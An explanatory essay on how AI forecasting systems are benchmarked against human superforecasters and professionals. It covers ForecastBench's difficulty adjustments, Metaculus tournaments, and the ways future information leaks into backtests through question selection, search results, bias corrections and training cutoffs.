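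On the Tournament leaderboard, the difficulty of a market question is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. Suppose an event happens after the market gave it 60% and a forecaster gave it 70%. The market's error is 0.16 and the forecaster's is 0.09, so the forecaster gains 0.07. Suppose another event happens after the market gave it 95% and the forecaster gave it 90%. The forecaster's error is only 0.01, but the market's is 0.0025, so the forecaster loses 0.0075.

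If the event's true probability is $q$, the forecaster's probability is $p$ and the market price is $m$, the expected difference between their errors is

$$(p-q)^2-(m-q)^2$$

The unavoidable error, $q(1-q)$, is the same for the forecaster and the market, so it cancels. This makes the adjusted score much better than a raw Brier score for comparing question sets with different base rates. But the market's error, $(m-q)^2$, remains. Comparing people in 2024 with AI systems in 2026 therefore assumes that market prices were, on average, equally close to the true probabilities in both question sets. If prices have become more accurate since 2024, perhaps because traders now use AI, a forecaster needs more skill to get the same adjusted score.

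**Dataset questions.** These have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from the forecasters' results, using a two-way fixed effects model:

$$BS_{fi} = \alpha_f + \gamma_i + \varepsilon_{fi}$$

The squared error of forecaster $f$ on question $i$ is the sum of a number for the forecaster, a number for the question, and noise. Forecasters who answer questions from more than one period connect those periods. Here is an invented example with average Brier scores:

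| | 2024 questions | 2026 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.10 | |
| Older model | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Newer model | | 0.14 |

The older model's error rose by 0.05, so the method treats the 2026 questions as 0.05 harder. The newer model's error of 0.14 then counts as 0.09 on the 2024 scale, which is lower than the superforecasters' error.

This conclusion assumes the older model was equally good in both years. If the questions were only 0.02 harder, and the older model lost the other 0.03 because its knowledge had become outdated, the newer model's score should be 0.12, which would put it behind the superforecasters.

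According to Dominus, ForecastBench limits this error by excluding models from its difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past their training cutoff. No single model can therefore link July 2024 to July 2026, so the estimate relies on a chain of models, and any accuracy a model loses in the first year after its cutoff still affects the result. If the linking models typically got worse by 0.01 a year, the chain would overstate the difficulty of the 2026 questions by about 0.02, which would favor newer systems. The real loss may be smaller, because each dataset question includes the current value of whatever it asks about.

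Both adjustments also assume that a harder question adds the same amount to everyone's error. Dominus tested this on 423,396 resolved market forecasts. For each one-unit increase in the market's squared error, the average forecaster's increased by only about 0.67. The average forecaster therefore does better relative to the market on questions where the market's error is larger, so a set with more hard questions makes forecasters look better than they are.

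This mattered little for the human comparison. The effect was weaker among strong forecasters, and reweighting for the superforecasters' mix of questions changed their expected score by only 0.0006. The check accounts for differences in market uncertainty, but it can't show whether prices became more accurate between 2024 and 2026.

The institute also tested its method on simulated forecasters whose true ranking was known. Dominus reports that the rank correlation with the true ranking was 0.91 for the adjusted score and 0.64 for the ordinary Brier score. The adjustment is clearly worth making, but the adjusted score can still put forecasters of similar skill in the wrong order.

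### The Brier Index

Since March 2026, ForecastBench has published its scores on a new scale. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define it as

$$\text{Brier Index} = 100\times\left(1-\sqrt{\text{Brier score}}\right)$$

A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one that always answers 50% scores 50. ForecastBench averages the adjusted Brier scores before applying the formula, so forecasters rank in the same order on the index as on the average scores. At the time of the change, the superforecasters had an overall score of 0.086, or an index of 70.6, and the best AI systems had 0.103, or 67.9.

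Kučinskas and colleagues first called the index strictly proper, but they withdrew the claim after readers pointed out the mistake. On a single question, the index rewards a forecaster for answering 0% or 100% instead of the probability it believes. This incentive almost disappears over many independent questions. With ten questions that each have a true probability of 70%, the best answer is already very close to 70%.

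The square root also changes the apparent speed of progress. A straight line fitted to the best models' Brier scores reaches the superforecasters' level in March 2027, while one fitted to their Brier Index reaches it in May 2027. Both projections have 95% intervals about two years wide.

### The parity claim of July 2026

The institute announced likely parity in July 2026, well before either date. It tested the null hypothesis that an AI system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for the top system (from Cassi AI), 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI systems, and 0.14 for a Google DeepMind system.

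These p-values are too high to rule out equal accuracy, but they don't show that accuracy is equal, since a noisy comparison can give a high p-value even when there is a real gap. They also can't reveal a systematic error in the difficulty adjustment. The Forecasting Research Institute also cautioned that many confidence intervals overlap substantially, that results may shift as more questions resolve, and that the extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable over time.

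AI systems had already matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. In July, Cassi's system also ranked above them on market questions. The institute considers this significant because market questions often require judgment about unusual events, while dataset questions favor systems that can look up a lot of data and work out base rates.

Good Judgment, which sells the services of superforecasters and so has a commercial interest in the result, objected to the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It mainly complained that the institute measures improving AI systems against a "frozen human baseline". It also argued that superforecasters normally work in teams and update their forecasts, but those in the 2024 round worked largely alone.

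The complaint about the date of the forecasts concerns drift, and the institute's own caveats support it. Human forecasters may also have improved since 2024, including by using AI. The complaint that the forecasters worked alone concerns the study's design, and would have been just as valid in July 2024. A new round in the same format would update the baseline but still wouldn't measure superforecasters at their best.

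Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that developers now know the data sources for the dataset questions and can train their systems for them, while the superforecasters were seeing the format for the first time. Some of the AI systems' progress on these questions may therefore not carry over to other questions, even if the difficulty adjustment is perfect.

In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one superforecaster pointed out that an AI system will eventually beat the human score by luck if there are enough entries. This is a serious problem for anyone who looks only at the top of the leaderboard, since the benchmark had tested 527 forecasters by August 2026. Parity with humans would be more convincing if a system chosen in advance matched a new group of people on new questions.

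### What the market price contributes

Some AI systems do well on market questions by copying the price in their prompts. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen, and that it gave the exact market price on 26 of 122 questions.

The institute runs its own baseline models on the same questions with and without the price, which shows how much the price helps. Dominus calculated a median improvement of 15.7 index points. Without the price, these models typically scored 51.5, barely better than answering 50% every time. With it, they typically scored 68.1, still below the 70.9 they would have got by copying the price.

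The superforecasters also saw market prices, but did better than the market. On their 57 resolved questions, they had a Brier score of 0.0830, compared with 0.1003 for the price on the due date. The difference of −0.0173 has a 95% interval from −0.0354 to −0.0016. Cassi's difference was −0.0220, with an interval from −0.0403 to −0.0055. Of the 527 forecasters, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for multiple tests.

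Cassi's lead over the superforecasters is therefore 0.0047, much smaller than the uncertainty in either result. The lead would also disappear if the prices' average squared distance from the true probabilities were 0.005 larger for Cassi's questions than for the superforecasters'.

Forecasters with similar scores can add different amounts of information to the market price. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), from a company that develops forecasting systems, measured how much a forecast improves a prediction that already uses that price. Across 25 ForecastBench rounds, frontier models added about 0.001 nats per question, which corresponds to a 0.1% higher probability for the actual outcome. The superforecasters added about 0.09 nats, or 9%.

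Externally submitted systems with research tools did somewhat better than the plain models, though the evidence was fragile. The near-zero result therefore doesn't establish how much a system like Cassi's adds. The human figure comes from 23 superforecasters in the same July 2024 round, so it has the same weakness as the baseline it supports.

### A human score that fell without new forecasts

On April 9, 2026, the superforecasters had a Brier Index of 80.3 on market questions. By August 10 it was 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts. Dominus traced the fall to $\bar\gamma$, the average difficulty that the benchmark adds back to everyone's score. The average rose by 36.9% as the pool of resolved questions changed:

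| | April 9 | August 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average market error, $\bar\gamma$ | 0.0561 | 0.0768 |
| Superforecasters' error minus the market's | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
| Superforecasters' adjusted Brier score | 0.0388 | 0.0595 |
| Superforecasters' Brier Index | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| Brier Index of the due-date market price | 76.3 | 72.3 |

The calculation matches the institute's published formula for the index, and Good Judgment reported the same 80.3 in April. For August, Dominus also compared the implied average of 0.0768 with the average of the institute's published question difficulties, which was 0.0769.

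The April average has less support because it is only inferred from the index. That calculation assumes the superforecasters' −0.0173 was the same in April, but one more of their questions resolved in July. Even if their squared error on that question differed from the market's by 0.2, the average difficulty would still have risen by 28% to 45%. The explanation is therefore convincing, though the evidence doesn't support a figure as precise as 36.9%.

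The change doesn't affect who ranks first on a given date, because everyone's score includes the same average, but it makes comparisons between dates misleading. In August, Cassi had an index of 76.6, one point ahead of the superforecasters on the August scale. Comparing that score with the superforecasters' 80.3 from April would wrongly put Cassi 3.7 points behind.

Gaps between forecasters change too. In April the nearest AI system had an index of 75.8, which was 4.5 points behind the superforecasters. If neither side's error relative to the market had changed, the gap would still have shrunk to 3.8 points in August. This is because the index uses a square root, so the same difference in Brier score produces a smaller gap when both scores are worse.

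Dominus recommends publishing each forecaster's difference from the market and the score for simply copying the price shown. Both would be useful, because the difference doesn't change when unrelated questions enter the pool, and the copying score shows how much of a high index a system could get by copying alone.

The institute planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026 but does not appear to have published results by early December. Good Judgment argued that a similar round would merely "reset the clock". A new baseline will also age, but the round could test the difficulty adjustment. If new AI systems and superforecasters answered the same questions, the institute could compare the measured gap between them with the gap it had extrapolated from 2024. A substantial difference would mean that either the adjustment had failed or the superforecasters had changed.

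### People and bots in the same season

Metaculus avoids extrapolation by hiring people for each comparison. In its FutureEval tournaments, formerly called AI Benchmarking, ten professionals answer about 100 of the bots' questions. Metaculus said the original design gave people one to three days to forecast and hid the platform's crowd forecast from both them and the bots. Bots also can't see the professionals' forecasts.

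Metaculus picks the ten best bots by their results on questions that the professionals don't answer, so luck on the shared questions doesn't affect which bots make the team. Metaculus then combines each team's forecasts, using the median for yes/no questions, and calculates a head-to-head score. On a yes/no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals'. If the bots gave it 80% and the professionals 90%, the bots score 100 × ln(0.8/0.9), or −11.8.

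Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* and the later summer report by Wilson give these averages, where a negative number means that the professionals did better:

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
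| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The summer interval is estimated from the reported p-value of 0.935. The rise between Q2 2025 and spring 2026 is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The further rise in summer could easily be due to chance (p = 0.784).

In July, Good Judgment praised Metaculus for keeping its human benchmark fresh and cited Metaculus's reports of large leads for the professionals. Metaculus did not publish the spring result until September, in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026).

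Comparisons between seasons are less reliable than comparisons within a season, where both teams face the same questions. Metaculus added multiple-choice questions in Q1 2025 and simplified its method for choosing the bot team at about the same time. The number of bots also grew from 173 in spring 2026 to 274 in summer, which gave Metaculus more candidates for the top ten.

The change in the mix of question types explains little of the bots' improvement. Metaculus found that between Q2 2025 and spring 2026, their score rose from −14.8 to −2.5 on yes/no questions, from −32.9 to −5.0 on multiple-choice questions, and from −23.2 to +3.5 on numeric questions. Weighting the Q2 scores by the spring mix gives about −18, far below the actual spring result.

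It is harder to rule out a change in how predictable the questions were. If both teams give 99% to nearly every outcome that occurs, their score will be close to zero whichever team is more skilled. The intervals imply that the score's standard deviation across questions fell from about 42 points in Q2 2025 to about 18 in spring 2026. The bots may have learned to forecast more like the professionals, or the questions may have left less room for disagreement.

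The result also depends on whether one compares teams or individuals. In spring, the bot and professional teams were almost level, but nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. In summer, four professionals did. Taking a team's median can cancel out its members' separate mistakes, so a bot team can nearly match the professionals even when its individual bots don't.

The choice of human opponents matters just as much in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest in which bots and people compete directly. According to Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026*, a Metaculus bot using Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring cup, in the top 3%. Among the 54 people who forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions, it would also have come 33rd, below the middle. De Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents held five of the top ten places in August,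 during the summer cup. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that enters such contests.

A live human baseline can also hide progress. If professionals and bots improve equally, the head-to-head score stays the same. Rankings among bots can hide progress too. Metaculus enters its own bots, which combine current language models with a prompt that has changed little since 2024. The best of them came first in Q1 2025, second in Q2 2025 and tenth in fall 2025, and in spring 2026 none made the top ten. They fell in the rankings because the competing bots had improved, not because the models inside them had become worse. Metaculus could make the seasons comparable by entering one unchanged bot every time, though that bot's knowledge would become outdated, as it does in ForecastBench's older models.

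## Backtests that use information from the future

Backtests avoid the changing question sets of live benchmarks, but evaluators prepare them after the events, so later information can get in. This temporal leakage can come from outcomes the model has memorized, which *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) measures. It can also come from the choice of questions, from search results, or from the evaluator's corrections to the forecasts.

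### Questions that could only have resolved one way

Choosing only resolved questions for a backtest can reveal their answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of a question asked in 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100, which an evaluator includes in a 2025 backtest. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could have resolved by 2025 only if the answer was "no". A forecaster given the date of the backtest can infer this without any information about her health.

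Leaked answers are more often "yes" than "no". Many questions ask whether something will happen by a deadline. If it happens early, the question resolves early; otherwise, the question usually stays open until the deadline. An evaluator who keeps only resolved questions therefore includes the early "yes" answers but drops the questions that are still open, including those that will later resolve "no".

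For example, suppose 200 questions each have a 20% chance of resolving "yes". Half of them have passed their deadlines, and 20 of those resolved "yes" and 80 "no". The other half have later deadlines. Ten of these events have already happened, and 90 questions are still open. The evaluator keeps the 110 resolved questions, of which 30, or 27%, resolved "yes". Here are two forecasters that can't tell likely events from unlikely ones:

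| Forecast | Brier score | Skill against the 27% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% every time | 0.204 | −0.03 |
| 100% if the deadline is still to come, otherwise 20% | 0.145 | 0.27 |

The selection has raised the base rate and given a good skill score to a forecaster that only compares dates.

*Pitfalls* found such questions in published datasets. In a dataset by Halawi and colleagues, whose questions resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, at least 3.8% had resolved early, so a forecaster could deduce the answer. In a dataset by Tao and colleagues, whose questions had all resolved by August 2024, the share was at least 10%, slightly more than in the invented example. *Pitfalls* does not show that any forecaster exploited these questions. To do so, a forecaster would have to know or guess that it was in a backtest.

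The paper's remedy is to use a question only if the evaluator could have checked every possible answer by the time of the test. In the example, this would remove all 100 questions with later deadlines and restore the base rate to 20%. But it leaves fewer questions, especially about the distant future. If a model's training data end six months before the test, the evaluator can use only questions with deadlines in those six months. The rule also doesn't exclude questions that someone wrote after learning the outcome.

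### Questions written from later news

Some evaluators produce thousands of questions with little effort by having a language model write them from news articles. But news reports mostly describe things that happened. One question in a dataset by Dai and colleagues asks whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, and a forecaster given the question's source should answer "yes". *Pitfalls* estimates that over 90% of the dataset's questions are this specific, but calls the estimate subjective.

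The paper measures how much the wording reveals by training DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, to answer such questions without any documents. DeBERTa was trained on earlier questions and tested on later ones. It was more than 80% accurate on Dai and colleagues' yes/no questions, where always giving the same answer would score 50%. The appendix also reports up to 80% on questions with four options, where guessing would score 25%. DeBERTa still got 55% right on new four-option questions generated with a more recent language model and better prompts. On yes/no questions from Metaculus and Manifold, it got only 55% and 59% right. A model from 2021 could not have known the outcomes, so its high scores on the news questions must come largely from patterns in how they were worded.

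Question writers can edit out the most obvious clues. Wang and colleagues report that over 40% of the questions selected for OpenForesight, another dataset based on news articles, contained the answer before its developers edited them. Other developers balance the answers by adding altered versions of each question that resolve the opposite way, but *Pitfalls* found that the questions were still too specific. Datasets based on news also omit some questions that people would have asked. If a company closes early in 2025, journalists stop writing about it, so a generator is unlikely to ask about its revenue for late 2025, although investors might well have asked about that in 2024.

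Balancing the answers can also make a question set less realistic. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen et al., 2026) started with 3,427 Polymarket questions, 83% of which had resolved "no". For each question, a language model searched old Reddit posts and judged how strongly they supported the outcome that later occurred. Ye and colleagues kept only questions with strong support and selected 106 that had resolved "yes" and 110 "no".

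Selecting the questions this way raised the base rate from 17% to 49%. A forecaster that always answered 17% would have a Brier score of 0.14 on the original questions but 0.35 on the selected ones. The second score is worse than it would get by always answering 50%. A system that had correctly learned how rarely such events happen would therefore look badly calibrated.

The selection also favors systems that search. Access to the Reddit archive improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models that Ye and colleagues tested. But the researchers had selected only questions for which the archive supported the right answer, so the benefit on ordinary questions may be smaller. Even on the selected questions, searching made models less accurate about entertainment. Most of the entertainment questions were about whether a song would top the Billboard chart, and nearly all resolved "no". The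 models usually predicted "no" without search, but fans' enthusiasm misled them when they searched.

Wang and colleagues avoid most of these problems by finding events that were still undecided on the forecast date. They use calendars and news published before that date, and prediction markets that were open at the time. For regular releases such as economic statistics, a fixed rule sets the question's threshold from earlier values. This is better than writing questions from reports of outcomes, though some questions in the first version of their benchmark were written with the outcomes visible.

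### Search results from after the forecast date

To hide later pages from a forecaster that searches the web, evaluators often rely on a search engine's date filter. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested the filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 resolved Metaculus questions. They asked for pages from before each question opened and collected about 100 pages per question. A language model then rated how much later information each page contained. These are the shares of questions with at least one page at or above each level:

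| Later information on the page | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| On the topic, but no help with the answer | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| A weak hint | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| Strong evidence for the answer | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| The answer itself | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The ratings are imperfect but good enough to show that the problem is common. On 134 pages that people also rated, the model's rating matched the human rating exactly 76% of the time, and most of the rest differed by one level.

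Some pages had changed since they first appeared. One question, with a cutoff in November 2021, asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The filter let through a 2017 missile database whose editors had added launches up to 2023. It also let through a 2016 article whose own text was harmless but whose "related articles" box mentioned a launch in December 2023. Checking the date on the page doesn't always help. One page gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.

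An event's absence from a later article can also reveal the answer. For a question about whether the US and Iran would be at war by 2024, the search returned a CNN timeline of their conflict from 1951 to 2025 that mentioned no such war.

Older questions had more leakage, presumably because their pages had more time to change. On Google, 46% of pages contained information from after the cutoff when the cutoff was in 2021, compared with 27% when it was in 2025. A backtest over several years could therefore show skill declining towards the present even if the forecaster was equally good throughout.

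To measure the effect on scores, El Lahib and colleagues gave different sets of pages to the open model gpt-oss-120b. They used 93 yes/no questions from 2025, all with at least one page that revealed the answer:

| Pages given to the model | Average number of pages | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 |
| Only pages without later information | 73.5 | 0.242 |
| Only pages with strong evidence or the answer | 4.8 | 0.108 |
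| Only pages with the answer | 2.6 | 0.129 |

Leaked pages cut the Brier score by more than half, while clean pages hardly helped. That drop doesn't measure how much leakage inflates a typical backtest, because most questions had no page that gave the answer, and because the model saw only leaked pages in the leaked condition. If about five of 100 pages leaked strongly, a forecaster that read ten at random would see at least one of the five only about 40% of the time. A good search engine could raise that chance by ranking the most relevant pages first.

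The order of search results can leak information about the future even if every page predates the cutoff. *Pitfalls* reports that when a Google search for "wuhan" was limited to results from before December 2018, the Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently. A search for "jan 6" limited to before 2020 returned pages about US politics, including an article about the Electoral College. These topics became strongly associated with the search terms only after the pandemic and the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Google's current ranking reflects those associations, so it can reveal to a forecaster what later became important. The examples are suggestive but not conclusive, because nobody can run the same searches on Google as it was in 2018.

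### Filtering live search results

One remedy is to check the text of every search result before the forecaster sees it. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* reports that the Brave search engine's date filter was quite reliable, but that a second filter based on content was still necessary.

Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *OracleProto*, measured how much such a filter changes scores. They set a date limit one day before each question resolved, and a language model removed results that mentioned anything after that date. This model could see the page and the date limit but not the question or its answer. Four forecasting models answered 300 questions three times under each of three conditions. Searches drew on saved results, so changes in the live web could not affect the comparison. The score runs from 0 to 100, and random guessing would get about 34:

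| Model | No search | Date limit and content filter | Date limit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 45.5 | 56.1 | 72.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 41.5 | 58.1 | 73.2 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 42.2 | 60.8 | 73.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 41.1 | 58.9 | 72.0 |

Removing the content filter raised scores by 13 to 16 points, more than the 11 points between the best and worst of 27 model configurations in Ma and colleagues' main benchmark. A system tested with only a date limit could therefore appear to beat much better systems tested with the filter. Removing the filter also changed the order of the four models, with Qwen falling from second place to last, although the gaps were small.

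Leakage does not explain all of the 13 to 16 points. The filter also removed schedules and speculation about later dates, which a real forecaster could have used, and it kept only 40% to 43% of the results. A less strict filter by Wang and colleagues accepted forecasts and plans published before the forecast date and kept 84% of pages. The two figures come from different questions and search engines, but they show that the share kept depends heavily on the filter's rule.

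A check of 10,000 search results that had passed Ma and colleagues' filter found facts from after the forecast date in 137, or 1.37%. Human reviewers confirmed all 137 leaks and found none in 1,000 of the remaining results, but missed leaks could raise the true share to about 1.7%. After filtering, the four models' saved searches had about seven or eight results per attempt. If leaks were spread evenly, roughly one attempt in ten would include one, though many leaks would be irrelevant to the question.

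No filter can help if the cutoff is too late. One of the 300 questions asked for the top three drivers in the 2026 Monaco Grand Prix. Its recorded resolution date was June 8, so the forecaster could read pages from June 7, including a report that named them. At its low reasoning setting, GPT-5.3 Codex found the report and was right in all three attempts. At its default setting, it did not search and was wrong every time.

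Ma and colleagues also include the resolution date in the prompt. The date is harmless for a scheduled race, but it could reveal the answer if the event might happen at any time. If two countries had until December to sign a treaty and the question resolved in June, they probably signed it.

A filter that has access to the correct answer can remove good evidence for it and make forecasters look worse than they are. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) uses such a filter on both search results and full pages. Wang and colleagues report that it removed a legitimate forecast of award nominations, published two days before the announcement, because the forecast matched the outcome.

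Removing pages that do leak can instead inflate a forecaster's backtest score. *Pitfalls* points out that the original version of an updated article may have contained misleading evidence. A forecaster working at the time might have believed it, but one in the backtest never sees the article and so avoids the mistake.

### Frozen archives

An archive of pages saved before the forecast date avoids the problem of later edits. The forecasting company FutureSearch builds one while its questions are still open. FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs* says that its research agents save 10,000 to 20,000 pages per question, which AI forecasters can later search without internet access. But the forecasters can find only what the agents collected, and each new set of questions needs a new archive built in advance. Wang and colleagues also say that FutureSearch's tool ranks the saved pages using a live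 Google search, so the order of results can still leak later information.

Evaluators don't need to plan ahead if they use a general archive. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) uses 17.4 million news articles from Common Crawl, a project that regularly saves copies of web pages. It dates each article by when Common Crawl saved it, because the dates on the articles range from 1995 to 2029. None of the 10,000 articles retrieved in its tests was saved after the relevant cutoff. But the paper uses only resolved questions, so those that resolved early could still cause leakage unless all their deadlines had passed. *FutureSim* (2026) also uses a fixed news archive. It blocks web access and lets AI agents read more articles as the simulated date advances.

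Ye and colleagues use 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026. Every search checks when a post was written, and the archived posts stay the same even if their authors later edit the originals. The model that ranks the results dates from 2025, before most of the forecast dates, so for those questions it can't have learned what became important later. This makes the archive a good defense against search leakage. Its main weaknesses are that it covers only 20 English-language communities and that the questions were selected by outcome.

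Wang and colleagues combine about 20 million news pages with old versions of Wikipedia articles. They rank results by matching words, using only word statistics from before the forecast date. *Pitfalls* recommends this kind of simple ranking, or an older language model, but warns that search quality may suffer.

They also tested whether search helps when it doesn't return leaked pages. Access to the archive improved the forecasts of all eight models, and GPT-6 Astra's Brier score fell from 0.209 to 0.180. That drop is much smaller than the one from 0.244 to 0.108 that leaked pages caused in El Lahib and colleagues' study, though the two studies used different questions and models.

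Comparing forecasts made with an archive to those made with filtered live search can help detect leakage. In Wang and colleagues' tests, live search scored higher than the archive for every model, but only by 0.3 to 1.5 points on the Brier Index. Some leakage could explain this, but so could better coverage. Questions about technology, health and culture often depend on pages from companies and regulators, which a news archive may not contain. On those questions, adding live search to the archive raised the average gain from about 1.7–3.5 points to 4.0–6.3. A backtest on a frozen archive can therefore underestimate how well a forecaster would do with the whole web.

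### Corrections that use the test period

Leakage can also enter after the forecasts are made, through the choice of years used to correct them for bias. Climate models have systematic biases. A model might, for example, predict a Pacific that is on average 1 °C too warm six months ahead. Scientists remove the bias by subtracting the model's average forecast for the same time of year and lead time, calculated over a set of years. They then compare the result with the observed temperature minus the observed average over the same years.

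Risbey, Squire and colleagues (2021), in *Standard assessments of climate forecast skill can be misleading*, tested this on forecasts of the Pacific temperatures that define El Niño. They used 1982–1998 as a training period and tested nine climate models on 1999–2016. A correction is "fair" if it uses only information that was available when the forecast was made:

| Correction | Years used for the average |
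|---|---|
| Fair | 1982–1998 |
| Fair-sliding | The 17 years up to the forecast |
| Fair-all | All years from 1982 up to the forecast |
| Unfair | The test period itself |
| Cross-validated unfair | The test period without the years closest to the forecast |

Risbey and colleagues compared two sets of forecasts by counting how often each was closer to the observed temperature. Six months ahead, forecasts with the unfair correction were closer more often than those with the fair one for almost every model. For four of the models, they were closer in about 80% of the comparisons.

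The reason is that the models' biases changed between the two periods. Let $B_1$ be a model's average error in the training period and $B_2$ its average error in the test period. The fair correction subtracts $B_1$, which leaves an average error of $B_2 - B_1$ and adds $(B_2-B_1)^2$ to the mean squared error. The unfair correction subtracts $B_2$ and leaves no average error. One model's forecasts were still about 1 °C too warm after the fair correction, twice the 0.5 °C threshold for El Niño. Nobody using the model in real time could have removed that error.

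The unfair correction did not help all models equally, and it changed their ranking, because some models' biases had changed much more than others'. Two models, florA and aer04, were among the best with the unfair correction and among the worst with the fair one. The three fair corrections gave much more similar rankings. Fair-sliding and fair-all eventually produced somewhat better forecasts than the fixed training period, because their averages included more recent years.

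### Why cross-validation doesn't help

World Meteorological Organization guidelines recommend cross-validation, which leaves out the forecast being corrected when calculating the average. Risbey and colleagues left out as many as seven years around each forecast, but the results were almost the same as with the ordinary unfair correction. The remaining years still came from the test period, so their average bias was close to $B_2$. Cross-validation stops a forecast from influencing its own correction, but the correction still uses information from the rest of the test period.

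The same thing can happen when an evaluator recalibrates an AI forecaster by adjusting its probabilities to match how often events happen. Suppose the base rate has risen from 10% to 30% in the backtest period, as in the stale-baseline example, but the forecaster still answers 10% every time. If the evaluator uses the backtest's outcomes to change those answers to 30%, the forecaster's expected Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.21. With ten-fold cross-validation, the evaluator would calculate the rate from nine-tenths of the questions, apply it to the remaining tenth, and repeat this for each tenth. Each rate would still be about 30%, so the score would still be about 0.21. But nobody had the data to make that correction on the first day of the period.

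Unfair corrections are useful for estimating how well a model would do if its bias were completely removed, and they let scientists use more of a short record. But it is a mistake to present the result as the skill users can expect. Risbey and colleagues note that much of the estimated value of seasonal forecasts for Australian farming comes from backtests with unfair corrections.

Even after a fair correction, results depend on the test period. With the original split, the climate models were better than a simple statistical model at predicting the start of El Niño. When Risbey and colleagues swapped the training and test periods, this advantage disappeared. For La Niña, the climate models did better only after the swap. Their forecasts had become warmer between the two periods, which happened to help them predict warming with the original split and cooling after the swap. Each test contained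 only about half a dozen El Niño starts, so neither result is strong evidence about skill in general.

An AI evaluator can copy the fair-sliding method by recalibrating each forecast with only the outcomes known on its forecast date. But the evaluator should use only questions whose deadlines had passed by then. Otherwise, the recent data will contain too many early "yes" answers, and the correction will push the forecaster's probabilities too high.

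## Training cutoffs and memorised outcomes

A backtest with no search and only fair corrections can still contain future information, because the language model's training data may include the outcomes. Evaluators usually respond by using only questions that resolved after the training cutoff, or by checking whether the model's scores get worse at that date. Both methods wrongly assume that the cutoff is a sharp boundary.

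### What a stated cutoff leaves open

Developers publish cutoffs to tell users the date after which a model's answers may be unreliable, not to help evaluators separate training data from test questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* points out that a cutoff may apply only to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Developers later train models on people's preferences between answers, and this data can contain information from after the cutoff. Some companies, such as Mistral, publish no cutoff.

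The paper gives a possible example of a model having information from after its stated cutoff. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023, and it normally denied knowing of any meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in 2023. When its instructions gave the cutoff as November 2023, it correctly dated the meeting to November 15. But in October the press had already discussed a November visit, so the date may have been a guess.

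A model may also lack knowledge of events before its stated cutoff. Text about the last few weeks before a cutoff is scarce, because articles take time to appear and developers take time to collect them. Coverage can vary by subject too. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, notes that Google gives a cutoff of March 2026 for Gemini 3.6 Flash but warns that the model's knowledge of some domains may end in January 2025.

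A model's release date is a safer limit than its stated cutoff, since developers rarely change a model's weights under the same version name. However, they can still add newer information to the instructions that start each conversation. *Pitfalls* suggests another option, which is to leave a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff. But developers now release models sooner after their cutoffs, so the gap may end at about the release date.

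### Recency looks like leakage

Models can also legitimately do better on questions near their cutoff because their information is still recent. A model with a December cutoff has a lot of information about the situation in January but less about the situation the following autumn. This difference produces the same decline in scores that evaluators take as a sign of memorized outcomes.

*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, by Zeyu Zhang and Bradly Stadie, demonstrates the problem using five leading models. Zhang and Stadie tested each model only on ForecastBench market questions that resolved at least 30 days after its stated cutoff. They compared the model's squared error with that of a crowd forecast, first on the earlier half of the questions and then on the later half. Relative to the crowd, four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061. The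 usual check would therefore have flagged these four for remembering events that happened after their training data ended.

The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, had a gap of only 0.017, but it had the latest cutoff and so the shortest test period. When Zhang and Stadie restricted all five models to that period, March to July 2026, the other four gaps shrank to between 0.001 and 0.015. They conclude that the original gaps came from recency, because a longer period includes both fresher and staler knowledge.

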